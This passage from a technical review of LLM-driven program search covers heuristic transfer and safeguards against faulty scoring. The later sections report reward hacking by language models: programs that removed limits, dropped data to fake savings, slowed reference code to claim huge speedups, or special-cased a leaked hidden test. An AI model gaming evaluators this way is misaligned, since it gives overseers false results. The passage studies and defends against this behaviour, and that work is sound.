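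FSW follows much the same principle as FS1. The search drew item sizes from a Weibull distribution with shape 3 and scale 45, so only about 9 percent of items have a size of 20 or less, and small gaps are hard to fill.

The comparison between neighbours can also make FSW fail badly. If every item has size 40, all the open bins have equal scores, which cancel out in the last line. An empty bin then scores highest, so each item gets its own bin. With a capacity of 100, the rule uses twice as many bins as necessary, and with a capacity of 500 it uses 12 times as many. Real lists are more varied, but this weakness may have contributed to the 61.7 percent excess that Liu and colleagues measured with bins of 500.

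Herrmann and Pallez also found the EoH rule hard to explain, although it does not compare neighbours. Its formula combines an exponential, a square root and a bonus for large gaps. Algebra shows that it also avoids medium-sized gaps. With bins of 100 and an item of size *s* from 25 to 49, the rule uses an open bin only if the gap left would be 0, 1 or more than *s*²/(100 − *s*). For example, an item of 40 never leaves a gap of 2 to 26 in an open bin. This pattern is hard to see in the code, though someone who already suspects it can easily check it.

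### The same idea with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez turned the shared principle into a rule with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*:

1. If the item would leave a gap of at most *a* in any bin, put it where the gap is smallest.
2. Otherwise, consider only bins where it would leave a gap larger than *b*, and choose among them by First Fit, Best Fit or Worst Fit.
3. If there is no such bin, open a new one.

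The first threshold allows small losses. Asta and colleagues had found that some losses are necessary. With items of size 5 to 10 and bins of capacity 20, packing became much worse when they banned every placement that left an unusable gap.

The best settings on the two original distributions gave these average results:

| | Sizes 20–100 | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 150 | 100 |
| Method in step 2 | First Fit | Worst Fit |
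| *a* and *b* | 5 and 24 | 1 and 21 |
| Fewer bins than the FunSearch rule | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| Fewer bins than EoH | not compared | 0.15% |
| Fewer bins than Best Fit | 2.71% | 3.39% |

The new rule beats FSW by only two or three bins in 2,000. If Herrmann and Pallez picked the thresholds on the same lists they used for the comparison, that margin is too high, though with 1,000 lists the error should be small. More importantly, two numbers are enough to match the evolved rules. Several other settings worked about as well, and on Weibull lists the new rule reached its full advantage with far fewer items than FSW needed.

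Herrmann and Pallez retuned the two thresholds for each of the other distributions but left the evolved rules unchanged. The wins described earlier therefore show that the idea is easy to adapt, not that one fixed version works everywhere. A fairer test would require a new FunSearch or EoH search for each distribution, which would take much more computation.

A stream of very small items fills each bin only until about *b* units remain, which gives the ratio *c*/(*c* − *b*) stated earlier. With *c* = 150 and *b* = 24, the ratio is about 1.19.

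Other lists give worse results. If every item has size 65, a second item in a bin of 150 would leave a gap of 20, which lies between the two thresholds. The rule therefore gives each item its own bin and uses twice as many bins as necessary. Items of size 40 have the same effect with the Weibull settings, so the 27 percent limit given earlier for those settings is too low.

### Readable and interpretable code

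Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", meaning easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. Herrmann and Pallez use a stricter definition from earlier research, under which a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. They conclude that someone reading the code for FSW or EoH could not have predicted that the rule would beat Best Fit.

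Both claims can be true because their standards differ. The stricter standard matters more when deciding whether a rule is safe for new items. FS1 nearly meets it, since its thresholds show which gaps the rule avoids and how it will behave with larger bins. But five of its ten thresholds (9, 12, 15, 18 and 20) have no effect on any decision, even though the FunSearch researchers had edited their published programs for readability.

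By October 2025, 744 papers had cited FunSearch and 91 of them mentioned bin packing, but Herrmann and Pallez found none that built on the evolved rules. This is only weak evidence that the code is opaque, because many of the citing papers were about search methods rather than packing.

FunSearch's mathematical work is a better example of useful code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were looking for admissible sets, which are collections of vectors used to build large cap sets in many dimensions. They noticed that one program for vectors with 12 entries treated the positions as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the entries within any group left the set unchanged, then searched only for sets with this symmetry. The narrower search raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

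For that work, the researchers read the original program and also evolved it further, with a tiny penalty for each high-priority vector that the skeleton had to reject. The resulting program was longer but showed the pattern more clearly. They could also check the symmetry directly on the finished set, whereas an explanation of a packing rule has to hold for unseen lists of items.

Some recent projects use more than the best-scoring code to understand what a search has found. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict strategic decisions. Its researchers call the programs interpretable but treat them as hypotheses, and they study the simplest programs that predict well instead of the most accurate ones. *MadEvolve* (2026) presents a search system for cosmology in which a language model also writes a report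 comparing the evolved algorithm with the original. The researchers say these reports helped them separate meaningful changes from possible overfitting. Such a report still needs testing, as the approximate description of FSW shows.

### Earlier evolved rules

Özcan and Parkes (2011) evolved rules for randomly arriving items with evenly distributed sizes and a minimum above zero in *Policy Matrix Evolution for Generation of Heuristics*, although Herrmann and Pallez write that they know of no earlier research on such items. The 2016 study by Asta and colleagues covered exactly the sizes and capacity for which FunSearch evolved FS1. The best rule in that study used about 2.1 percent fewer bins than Best Fit.

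These older rules were also hard to interpret. Özcan and Parkes found that the best score tables were irregular, and they doubted that a simple formula could reproduce them. The two-threshold rule suggests that a simple rule can do as well, at least for sizes of 20 to 100. It saved 2.71 percent compared with Best Fit, although it was tested on much shorter lists than those in the 2016 study.

Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing Best Fit could be beaten may have helped them. They learned this from FunSearch's results, although the knowledge had been available seven years before FunSearch.

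## Evidence of transfer outside bin packing

In several other fields, evolved programs have kept much of their advantage on new inputs. Some of these results are much stronger evidence of transfer than others, because the new inputs range from fresh random matrices of the same kind used in the search to planning tasks from subject areas not used in it.

### Cache eviction at other compression ratios

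A cache-eviction policy's performance can depend on how much of the cache it has to discard. Poudel and colleagues at first scored policies with only 12 percent of the cache removed. Three rounds of search raised the score on RULER, a benchmark of long prompts, from 76.9 to 83.6. A fourth round, in which policies could also use the user's question, reached 85.5. When the researchers removed 25 percent of the cache instead, that last policy scored about 20 points lower than hand-designed policies. With 83 percent removed, it scored about 40 points lower.

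This was probably not purely a failure of transfer. In the researchers' later tests on one model, hand-designed policies scored 93.7 to 95.5 with 25 percent removed, so 85.5 with only 12 percent removed was already a poor score.

The researchers responded by changing the search itself. They moved it to a setting with 83 percent removed, reviewed 17 possible signals of a token's importance and started from a new program. The final policy adds up three measures of how much attention a token receives, with fixed weights. They tested it on two language models, two prompt lengths and five compression ratios, which makes 20 combinations. It ranked first in all 12 combinations with at least 75 percent of the cache removed. In the other eight, the methods scored too close together to separate. With 88 percent removed, the scores were:

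| Model | Prompt length in tokens | Final policy | Best hand-designed policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 84.6 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,192 | 89.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4,096 | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8,192 | 88.6 | 74.7 |

All 20 combinations use RULER, and the search had scored its candidates on small samples of the same benchmark. The policy did worse on LongBench-v2, which tests comprehension of long documents. With 83 percent of the cache removed, Llama answered 18.7 percent of the questions correctly with the new policy and 26.4 percent with a hand-designed one. Guessing among the four options would score 25 percent, so neither policy preserved much of the model's understanding.

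The evolutionary run contributed very little to the final policy. The starting program already scored about 91.2 at the search setting, and 91.4 after evolution changed its weights from 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. This small gain is doubtful, because the evolved policy scored 91.23 in another test in the same paper. Four runs of 500 iterations that began with the old signals never found the new ones. The good results on other models and ratios are therefore mainly evidence that the researchers chose good signals.

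### Least-squares solvers

A least-squares problem has more equations than unknowns, and solving it means finding the values that minimise the sum of the squared errors. Scientists do this when they fit a linear formula to data. Pirazzini and Lange (2026), in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*, used ShinkaEvolve to search for solvers that are fast on one kind of matrix. The evaluator timed each candidate against the starting program and penalised it if its answers missed a target accuracy.

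In the synthetic experiments, the search used 20 random matrices and the final test used ten new ones from the same generator. On matrices with 30,000 rows and 2,000 columns, the evolved solver was 1.42 times as fast as the best standard solver. In the particle physics experiment, the test data differed more from the search data. The search used ten blocks of 100,000 rows, and the test used three separate blocks of a million rows. The evolved solver took 20.7 seconds on average, half the 41.4 seconds of the best standard solver.

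One solver, evolved to bring the fitting error within 0.01 percent of the minimum, still outperformed the standard solvers when the matrices changed in size or condition number (a measure of how strongly a matrix magnifies small errors). It also worked with a looser target, but failed when the researchers asked for an accuracy 100 times higher.

The clearest failure involved a solver that saves time by sampling 3,800 of the 30,000 rows. It uses the sample to put the problem into an easier form, then improves its answer step by step on the full data. This works if the rows carry similar amounts of information. In a matrix with high coherence, a few rows carry information that no others contain, and a row of average length has only about a 13 percent chance of being sampled.

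Pirazzini and Lange ran this solver on nine kinds of matrix, 15 times each. It reached the target accuracy, an excess error of at most 0.0001, in all 75 runs on matrices with low coherence and in none of the 60 runs on matrices with high coherence. The worst errors on the four high-coherence kinds ranged from 0.83 to 23. The solver was also slower than the standard one on these matrices.

The researchers then repeated the search with two high-coherence matrices among the ten used for training. The new solver reached the target in 50 of the 60 high-coherence runs, and its worst error was 0.00027. It was about 6 percent slower than the first solver on ordinary matrices but still much faster than the standard one. Including a few unusual inputs in training was enough to prevent the worst errors, but a user who needs every answer to meet the target still could not rely on the new solver.

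### Document retrieval

BM25 is a decades-old formula for ranking documents in a search engine. It counts how often a document contains the words of a query, gives more weight to rare words and corrects for the document's length. *RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to improve it. The evaluator scored programs on 12 collections of queries and documents, and the researchers tested the best programs on 16 others. The score gives 80 percent of the weight to the share of relevant documents among the first 100 results and 20 percent to the quality of the top ten.

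They also varied how much of the program the search could change. The original formula scored 40.30 on the 12 datasets and 49.77 on the 16 new ones. The table gives the gains in points, and the last column divides the second gain by the first:

| What the search could change | Gain on the 12 datasets | Gain on the 16 new datasets | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants and ready-made variants | 2.57 | 0.70 | 27% |
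| Individual parts of the formula | 3.01 | 1.56 | 52% |
| Almost everything, step 177 | 4.05 | 1.43 | 35% |
| Almost everything, step 293 | 4.28 | 2.45 | 57% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the new datasets may have less room for improvement. Still, tuning constants gave the smallest gain on the search datasets and lost the largest share of it on the new ones. Between steps 177 and 293 of the least restricted search, the score rose by 0.23 points on the search datasets and by 1.02 on the new ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce.

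Nian and colleagues conclude that giving the search more freedom improves results on both groups of datasets. At similar budgets, however, the search that could change only individual parts did slightly better on new data, 51.33 against 51.20. The freest search did better only after its budget rose from 200 to 300 steps. Each kind of search was run only once, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

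Fourteen of the 16 new datasets are closely related to the ones used in the search, because they come from the same two collections, BEIR and BRIGHT. The share of relevant documents found rose by 5.4 points on the new BRIGHT datasets and 1.5 on the new BEIR ones. On the other two datasets, which come from a source the search had not used, that share rose by 1.1 points, although the quality of the top ten results improved by 2.4.

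The final program takes 649 milliseconds per query, 11 times as long as BM25. The evaluator did not include time in the score, so the search did not penalize slow programs. This program might be too slow for a search engine even though its rankings transfer.

### Routing

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In 2024, Liu and colleagues used EoH to evolve one rule in an existing method, guided local search. The method makes small changes to a route until none of them shortens it. The evolved rule then alters the distances between cities so that the search moves on to other routes. The evaluator used 64 maps, each with 100 cities placed at random in a square.

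The researchers tested the winning rule on new random maps and on 29 instances with up to 200 cities from TSPLib, a public collection that includes real maps. The table shows how much longer the routes were than the best known ones:

| Method | Random maps, 100 cities | TSPLib |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved rule | 0.025% | 0.28% |
| Best hand-designed rule | 0.035% | 0.36% |
| LEHD, a neural network | 0.577% | 1.92% |

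Routes look worse on TSPLib for every method, but this is partly an artefact, because TSPLib's official route lengths use distances rounded to whole numbers. The evolved rule still beat the hand-designed one, but only slightly. It did better on 11 instances, equally well on 13 and worse on 5, and one instance accounts for 44 percent of the difference in the averages.

EoH's rule for factory scheduling, which works inside a similar local search, gave a comparable result. Liu and colleagues evolved it on random problems with 50 jobs and tested it on a standard set with 20 to 200 jobs. Its schedules were on average 0.23 percent longer than the best known ones, compared with 0.36 percent for a hand-designed rule in the same framework. The processing times there are also random and evenly distributed, so the test mainly shows how well the rule transfers to problems of different sizes.

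Later studies have tried larger and more varied maps. *Beyond the Node* (2026) criticises earlier work for overfitting to small artificial maps, and its own heuristics performed best among those compared on TSPLib instances with more than 1,000 cities. In *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies* (2026), heuristics evolved on 50-city maps outperformed other evolved heuristics on 200-city maps and on TSPLib. In *EPOCH* (2026), heuristics evolved on random maps had the lowest average excess on 15 TSPLib instances with fewer than 500 cities.

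Each of these studies presents a new search method and reports that it did best. A heuristic can win such a comparison even after losing much of its own advantage, if its rivals have lost more. The *EPOCH* comparison also uses the ten best heuristics from each method's best run, so it is weak evidence of how a typical run would perform. The researchers scaled each map to fit the square used in the search. This removes one difference between the old and new maps, a difference in units like the one that made FunSearch's fixed thresholds fail.

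### Scheduling in Google's data centres

Jobs in a data centre need both processors and memory. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, no further job can use them. Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve to search for a rule that chooses a machine for each new job.

In the 2025 AlphaEvolve paper, the search scored rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The best rule then beat the existing rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used. Google later introduced it in all its data centres, where measurements agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

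The rule is very short. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs two processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with four free processors and 8 GB has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. One with four free processors and 32 GB has *m* = 0.125 and scores −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, which keeps its free processors and memory in balance. On the second, it would leave 28 GB of memory but only two processors to use it.

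This is the only case here with measurements from real use. Google measured *U* directly instead of estimating it from a test set. However, all the figures come from Google, and the published average does not show how the gain varies over time or between data centres. The result also covers only Google's workloads, but the rule does not have to handle any others.

In a May 2026 update, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve team reported that AlphaEvolve had reduced unnecessary writes in Google's Spanner database by 20 percent and improved FM Logistic's routing efficiency by 10.4 percent over a heavily optimised earlier solution. The update gives no details of tests on separate data, so it is unclear whether these figures come from the instances used in the search or from later operation.

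### Planning tasks from familiar and unfamiliar domains

A planner looks for a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks between stacks, that leads from a starting state to a goal. A heuristic estimates how far each state is from the goal, so the planner can try the most promising states first. The planner itself applies the rules of the task, so a bad heuristic can waste time but cannot produce an invalid plan.

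Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, used a very simple search. For each of eight domains, or types of task, a language model wrote 25 heuristics from the same prompt, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training tasks. The test tasks came from the same domains but were much larger. In the blocks domain, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488.

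The table compares the heuristics written by the model DeepSeek R1 with two standard ones. FF ran in the same slow Python planner. The additive heuristic, the best traditional one overall, ran in a much faster C++ planner:

| Domain (90 test tasks each) | FF, Python | Additive, C++ | DeepSeek R1, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 | 44 | 66 |
| Spanner | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Transport | 29 | 51 | 59 |
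| Floortile | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| All eight domains | 243 | 324 | 373 |

Blocksworld, Spanner and Transport account for 112 of the 130 additional tasks solved compared with FF. In Spanner, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners that can each be used once to tighten a nut at the end, and it can't go back for a spanner it has passed. DeepSeek R1's heuristic assigns a spanner to every loose nut and adds a large penalty if there are too few spanners. This reasoning is correct for a corridor of any length, which probably explains why the heuristic still works on larger tasks.

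The language model may have known such strategies already, since Blocksworld is one of the oldest problems in the field and the competition that supplied the tasks took place in 2023. The results depended strongly on the model. A small version of DeepSeek R1 produced heuristics that solved 214 tasks, fewer than FF did.

In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for heuristics that work in any domain. They scored the heuristics on 100 tasks from ten domains, then tested them on 720 tasks from eight different domains. Their best heuristic solved 368 tasks, compared with 352 for the best of 19 hand-designed heuristics.

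The researchers chose that heuristic for its test results, so some of its lead may be luck. The hand-designed heuristic is likewise the best of 19 on the same tasks, so its score may also be partly luck. A user without test results would have to choose by training score. The program with the highest training score solved 306 test tasks, and nine of the hand-designed heuristics solved more.

That program ran out of memory on 358 tasks, while the best one did so on ten. A difference in time limits may explain this. In the search, the limit for each task was 30 seconds or slightly more than FF needed, whichever was longer, and three quarters of the score depended on speed. The test allowed 30 minutes but the same 8 GB of memory. A fast heuristic with poor guidance makes the planner store many states, which does little harm in 30 seconds but can fill the memory in 30 minutes. The program was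 indeed exceptionally fast on the test tasks it solved.

### Conditions that seem to favour transfer

These studies differ in their problems, their measures of success and the strength of the methods they compare, and researchers may be less likely to publish a heuristic that fails. Comparisons within a single study are therefore more reliable than patterns across studies, which are only suggestive.

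The best evidence that varied training instances help comes from the least-squares solvers, because the two searches differed only in their training matrices, though each was run only once. The retrieval search used 12 datasets, and the second planning study used ten domains. Both found programs that worked on new datasets or domains, but neither repeated its search with less varied data. The cache search changed its compression ratio, signals and starting program together, so its improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

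Using more varied inputs can also reduce a program's performance, and the loss seems to be much larger for some problems than for others. The more robust least-squares solver lost about 6 percent of its speed, whereas the bin-packing rules that FunSearch evolved on more varied lists lost nearly all their advantage over Best Fit.

A short program is not necessarily reliable. Google's scheduling rule and FunSearch's Weibull rule are both a few lines long, but Google's works across the company's data centres, while the Weibull rule came last on all 12 bin-packing datasets. In the retrieval study, the most complex program did best on new data. In planning, the program with the highest training score was simpler than the one that solved the most test tasks. A program's assumptions seem to matter more than its length. Google's rule uses only ratios and has no tuned thresholds, so it works the same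 way on machines of any size.

The size of a change doesn't reliably predict how much it will hurt a program's performance. Planning heuristics still worked on tasks many times larger than those in training, and a least-squares solver still worked on matrices with ten times as many rows. But a solver that was accurate on every ordinary matrix failed completely on high-coherence matrices of the same size. It matters more whether the change affects something the program depends on. Pirazzini and Lange could read the solver's code and see that it samples rows, a technique experts already knew to be fragile on high-coherence matrices, so they chose it for this test.

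## Safeguards and what each one can detect

A safeguard for program search can act on the candidate's code, the evaluator or the instances, and that choice limits which errors it can catch. Testing on fresh instances, for example, won't catch a validity check that accepts half-finished answers, because the check will accept them on those instances too.

### Limits on what the model may edit

A search system can protect the code that defines the task by having the user mark the part of the program that the model may change. When the model returns small edits, the system can reject any that fall outside the marked part. However, a complete new file replaces the whole program, including the code that defines the task.

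*Let the Barbarians In* reports that allowing full rewrites "significantly increases the frequency and subtlety of reward hacking" compared with small edits. On a task that assigns language models to GPUs, a rewritten program removed the memory limit. On Cloudcast, the data-transfer task, rewritten programs left out some of the data and appeared to cut costs by 90 percent. In both cases, allowing only small edits could have kept the changed code out of reach. The paper does not report how many exploits occurred with each kind of edit, so the size of the difference is unknown.

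Edit limits reduce only the scoring error that comes from tampering with the task's own code. In the same study, a program for balancing work between the parts of a language model got a high score by giving zero weight to 97 percent of those parts. An edit limit might not have stopped this, because distributing the work was the candidate's job. The researchers instead added an output contract, of the kind described earlier, requiring that every part receive at least one copy.

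Software also has to enforce the limit, since comments alone did not protect the off-limits function in the cache search. Small edits can keep a search from finding a better program that needs a different structure. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and moving to full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Before that move, they recommend removing any code that does not need to change from the file.

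### A second model that reads the code

Ishibashi and colleagues added a reviewer to their circle-packing searches. After the evaluator scores a program, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The system bars flagged programs from becoming parents. The table compares searches with and without the reviewer, each figure being the best valid score from two runs:

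| Model writing the programs | Could consult past attempts | With reviewer | Without reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but in their table the best valid score is never higher with a reviewer than without one. One reason may be that all the searches had the same token budget, and reviews used part of it. Searches with the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs when they included reviews. Chance could explain the rest, since there were only two runs per setting.

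No impossible score survived in the reviewed runs, so the reviewer served its main purpose. The cut-off at 3 mentioned earlier also removes such scores, but it requires a known limit on what is possible and cannot catch an exploit that raises a score by a believable 2 percent.

The researchers did not measure how often the reviewer was wrong. Even a fairly accurate reviewer can produce many false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose it catches 90 percent of exploits and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest programs. If 100 of 1,000 programs are exploits, it flags 90 of them, misses 10, and also flags 45 honest programs. If only 10 are exploits, it flags 9 of them and about 50 honest programs, so most of its flags are wrong. The exploits it misses may then have the highest scores in the population and become parents.

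Related work gives mixed evidence on whether a model's flags are reliable. Zhang and colleagues had two models review fast kernels, and a manual check upheld four of the six that both flagged. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used a model to label attacks on benchmark tasks and found no false alarms in the 49 tasks they checked by hand. But they had told the attacking agents to cheat, so most passing attempts really were exploits and a flag was likely to be right.

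It seems safer to test a flagged program further than to treat the flag as a verdict, at least if the program ranks near the top.

### Attacking and repairing the evaluator

Zhong and colleagues also searched for faults in the evaluators. They took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which AI agents work at the command line, and asked three leading models to pass each test without doing the task. The models could not read the evaluator's code, but they succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent. Many of these tasks had several separate faults, so fixing one would have left the others.

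Their repair method uses three agents in a loop:

1. A "hacker" tries to pass the evaluator without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts per round.
2. A "fixer" reads the successful attempt and changes the evaluator to block it.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. If its solution fails, the system undoes the change and tells the fixer why.

The loop stops when the hacker fails or after ten rounds. The researchers let the hacker read the evaluator's code so that it would find faults that a stronger model might later find without reading it. On one kernel task, the hacker found a way to slow down the reference program and reported a speedup of 93,862×. A model without access to the code did not find this fault in 49 attempts. Fixers could also share repairs between tasks that use the same testing software.

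The researchers ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then tested the repaired evaluators against a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Share of attempts that passed | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, the model's own attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, published exploits | 50% | 39% |
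| Terminal Bench, the model's own attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench is the easier case because its tasks share one evaluator, so a repair made for one task helps the rest. The Terminal Bench set used here has 77 varied tasks, each with its own tests. The KernelBench result also includes an attack as successful only if the reported speedup is at least 12×. Much smaller exploits would harm a program search, and the zeros do not rule those out.

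The 98 percent figure for honest KernelBench solutions required an extra step. To save computation, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution that never used the standard way of loading a custom kernel. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, so the final evaluator rejected every honest solution. They then had the fixer relax the overly strict rules. At an earlier stage, the same relaxation had let 61 percent of Gemini's own attacks through again, so part of the protection at that stage had come from rejecting nearly everything.

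The lower pass rate for honest solutions on Terminal Bench has a similar cause. In one task, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which blocked a fake result but also rejected legitimate solutions that used a slightly different method. This kind of error would be serious in a program search, because the aim is to find methods that differ from the reference. A search team can reduce the risk by giving the solver's role to several known programs that work in different ways.

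The method addresses scoring error, but it can repair only the faults its hacker finds. On Terminal Bench, published exploits devised by people remained much harder to block than those the model devised. Some tasks cannot be repaired because, from where the evaluator runs, it cannot distinguish an honest result from a fake one. Any repair also changes what a score means, so the team should finish repairs before the search starts or rescore the stored programs afterwards.

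### Held-out sets

A held-out set tests for overfitting if its instances are of the same kind as the search instances, and for distribution shift if they are deliberately different. Neither test can detect a scoring error if the same faulty evaluator scores the held-out set.

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, used a held-out test on 22 kernel tasks for Apple chips. Three language models improved a starting kernel on a few visible configurations, which differed in properties such as input size. One configuration stayed hidden until the end of the search, although the instructions required kernels to work on any configuration. The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5 percent faster than the starting kernel on the visible configurations, and 16 of them failed to keep such a gain on the hidden one:

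- Nine had tuned the code for the visible configurations and were slower, or hardly faster, on the hidden one.
- Two gave wrong answers on the hidden configuration.
- Three used a strategy that suited the visible data or sizes and lost its advantage elsewhere.
- Two had nothing wrong with them. The starting kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit on the hidden configuration, so no kernel could be much faster.

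One of the nine ran 2.1 times as fast as the starting kernel on the visible configurations but only 0.34 times as fast on the hidden one. It contained no special case for the tests. The model's rewrite of a shared routine worked well when the kernel used it three times but badly when the hidden configuration used it 15 times. A reviewer checking the code for cheating would probably have approved it.

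The test works only if the model cannot guess the hidden configuration. Three task descriptions had named it by mistake, and four kernels that passed contained a special path for it. When Gallego removed the names and repeated the searches, all four special paths disappeared. The overall pass rate hardly changed, but one kernel's speedup on the hidden configuration fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. Standard sizes and well-known parameters make poor hidden tests because a model can guess them.

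### Why held-out sets wear out

Whenever someone changes or chooses a program because of a held-out result, the program comes to depend on the held-out instances. Even when the set is used only to pick the best of ten finalists, the winner's score tends to overstate its true performance, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If the result is also given to the language model, the held-out set becomes part of the search.

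In Gallego's analysis, the worst-case inflation of the score grows in proportion to √(*k*/*N*), where *k* is the number of bits of feedback and *N* is the number of instances. Quadrupling the feedback therefore doubles this worst-case inflation, and quadrupling the number of instances halves it.

*VERSE* (2026), which presents a search for the code around a coding agent, uses several sets of tasks. The validation tasks both guide the edits and decide the winner, so validation accuracy can be too high, according to the paper. It also reports results on 108 separate tasks from March 2026 and 107 newer tasks from July. The March tasks are all in Python, but only 20 of the July tasks are, so the July set tests performance under distribution shift.

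Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to use one held-out set many times. Under their method, Thresholdout, the developer has no direct access to the held-out data. When the developer asks about a program, Thresholdout compares the program's average scores on the training and held-out sets. It returns the training score if the two differ by less than a threshold. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. The threshold also includes noise, so the developer can't work out its exact value.

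Suppose the threshold is 0.03. If a program scores 0.90 on the training instances and 0.89 on the held-out instances, the developer receives 0.90 and learns almost nothing about the held-out instances. If another program scores 0.95 and 0.85, the developer receives a score near 0.85 and learns that the program is overfitted, and the budget falls by one. Once the budget is gone, the developer can no longer query the held-out set.

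In a program search, the evaluator's instances would be the training set. The method suits a search with thousands of instances. With a few dozen, the noise needed for protection would hide the small gains from late candidates. The method also assumes that both sets contain the same kind of instance. If they differed systematically, the difference would exceed the threshold on nearly every question and use up the budget.

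The evaluator can also reveal less in each reply. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised a method of this type for contest leaderboards, and *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) describes it as a specialised form of held-out reuse. Bertran and colleagues' yes-or-no feedback, described earlier, is a stricter version, and agents that received it did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

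Too little detail in the feedback can still slow a search when the program has to handle varied cases. In an experiment in *Let the Barbarians In*, programs scheduled work on cheap cloud machines that the provider may withdraw at any time. They cut costs by 7.7 percent when the feedback gave only the average cost, by 13.0 percent when it detailed the five worst cases, and by 10.2 percent when it broke down every case. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop from 13.0 to 10.2 percent to overfitting.

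### Instances chosen to defeat the current program

A fixed set of instances exposes only the weaknesses its designers happened to test for. Some systems therefore look for new instances on which the current best program does badly, and add them to the evaluator during the search.

*RAISE* adds harder test cases to the evaluator while it searches for online bin packing rules. It starts with five lists of items with Weibull-distributed sizes. Every five generations, a separate evolutionary search varies the mix of item sizes to find the list that makes the current best rule waste the most bins. The new list must stay within a set distance of an original one, so that the rules are not tuned to extreme lists. It is then added to the evaluator, and all the rules are rescored.

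The test covered 60 datasets with five families of item sizes that the search had not used. The averages over all of them were:

| Rule | Average excess |
|---|---|
| EoH | 5.43% |
| Same system without the search for hard lists | 3.60% |
| Best Fit | 2.10% |
| *RAISE* | 1.95% |

The search for hard lists nearly halved the excess, which is the clearest measured benefit for this safeguard. The lead over Best Fit is much less certain because it depends on the allowed distance. *RAISE* compared four distances on a subset of these datasets, with bins of 200 and lists of 5,000 items. Two did worse than Best Fit, a third was ahead by 0.02 points, and the fourth, used for the main results, was ahead by 0.28. The comparison used test data, so part of that lead may be luck. *RAISE* also tested two versions with a looser distance limit, which had excesses of 2.01 and 5.96 percent. The paper describes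 these versions in overlapping terms, so it is hard to tell how much the limit itself contributes.

*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) also explains to the language model why its heuristic fails on the hard instances, then lets it write separate rules for different kinds of input. The resulting heuristics had about 28 times better worst-case performance than FunSearch's. MOSAIC, the system that evolves rules and instances together, uses a decision tree to mark the regions where each of two rules performs better. Gungordu and colleagues use these regions to guide later edits, but a user could also use them to see when not to rely on a rule.

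Hard instances do not help much if the score can average the failures away. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, studied a rule that accepts or rejects requests for space in a GPU batch as they arrive. The existing rule accepts them in order of arrival. They ran five searches for each of several objectives and tested the winners on later days of real data:

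| What the search used | Average gain | Request streams with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the existing rule | 29.8% | 7.5% |
| Average difference, with hard real streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% |
| *RAISE* | 35.5% | 7.4% |
| Average of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | Less than 0.01% |

Most of the losses came on short streams. The rules rejected small requests so that they could accept better ones later, but a short stream ended before those arrived. FunSearch's packing rules fail on short lists for the same reason. *RAISE* changed the requests' values but not the length of the streams, so it could not create the short streams that mattered most. The other attacker varied the length, but when scores were averaged, the large gains on long streams still outweighed the losses on short ones.

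The last row uses a different objective. For each stream, Karimi and colleagues subtract the existing rule's cost from the new rule's cost, then average the worst 5 percent of these differences. This average cannot be lower than the average over all streams, so if it is negative, the new rule is also better on average. Here the extra safety reduced the average gain by more than half. On two other tasks, packing virtual machines and placing servers, the same objective also produced larger average gains.

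### Which safeguard addresses which error

The table includes the safeguards from earlier sections:

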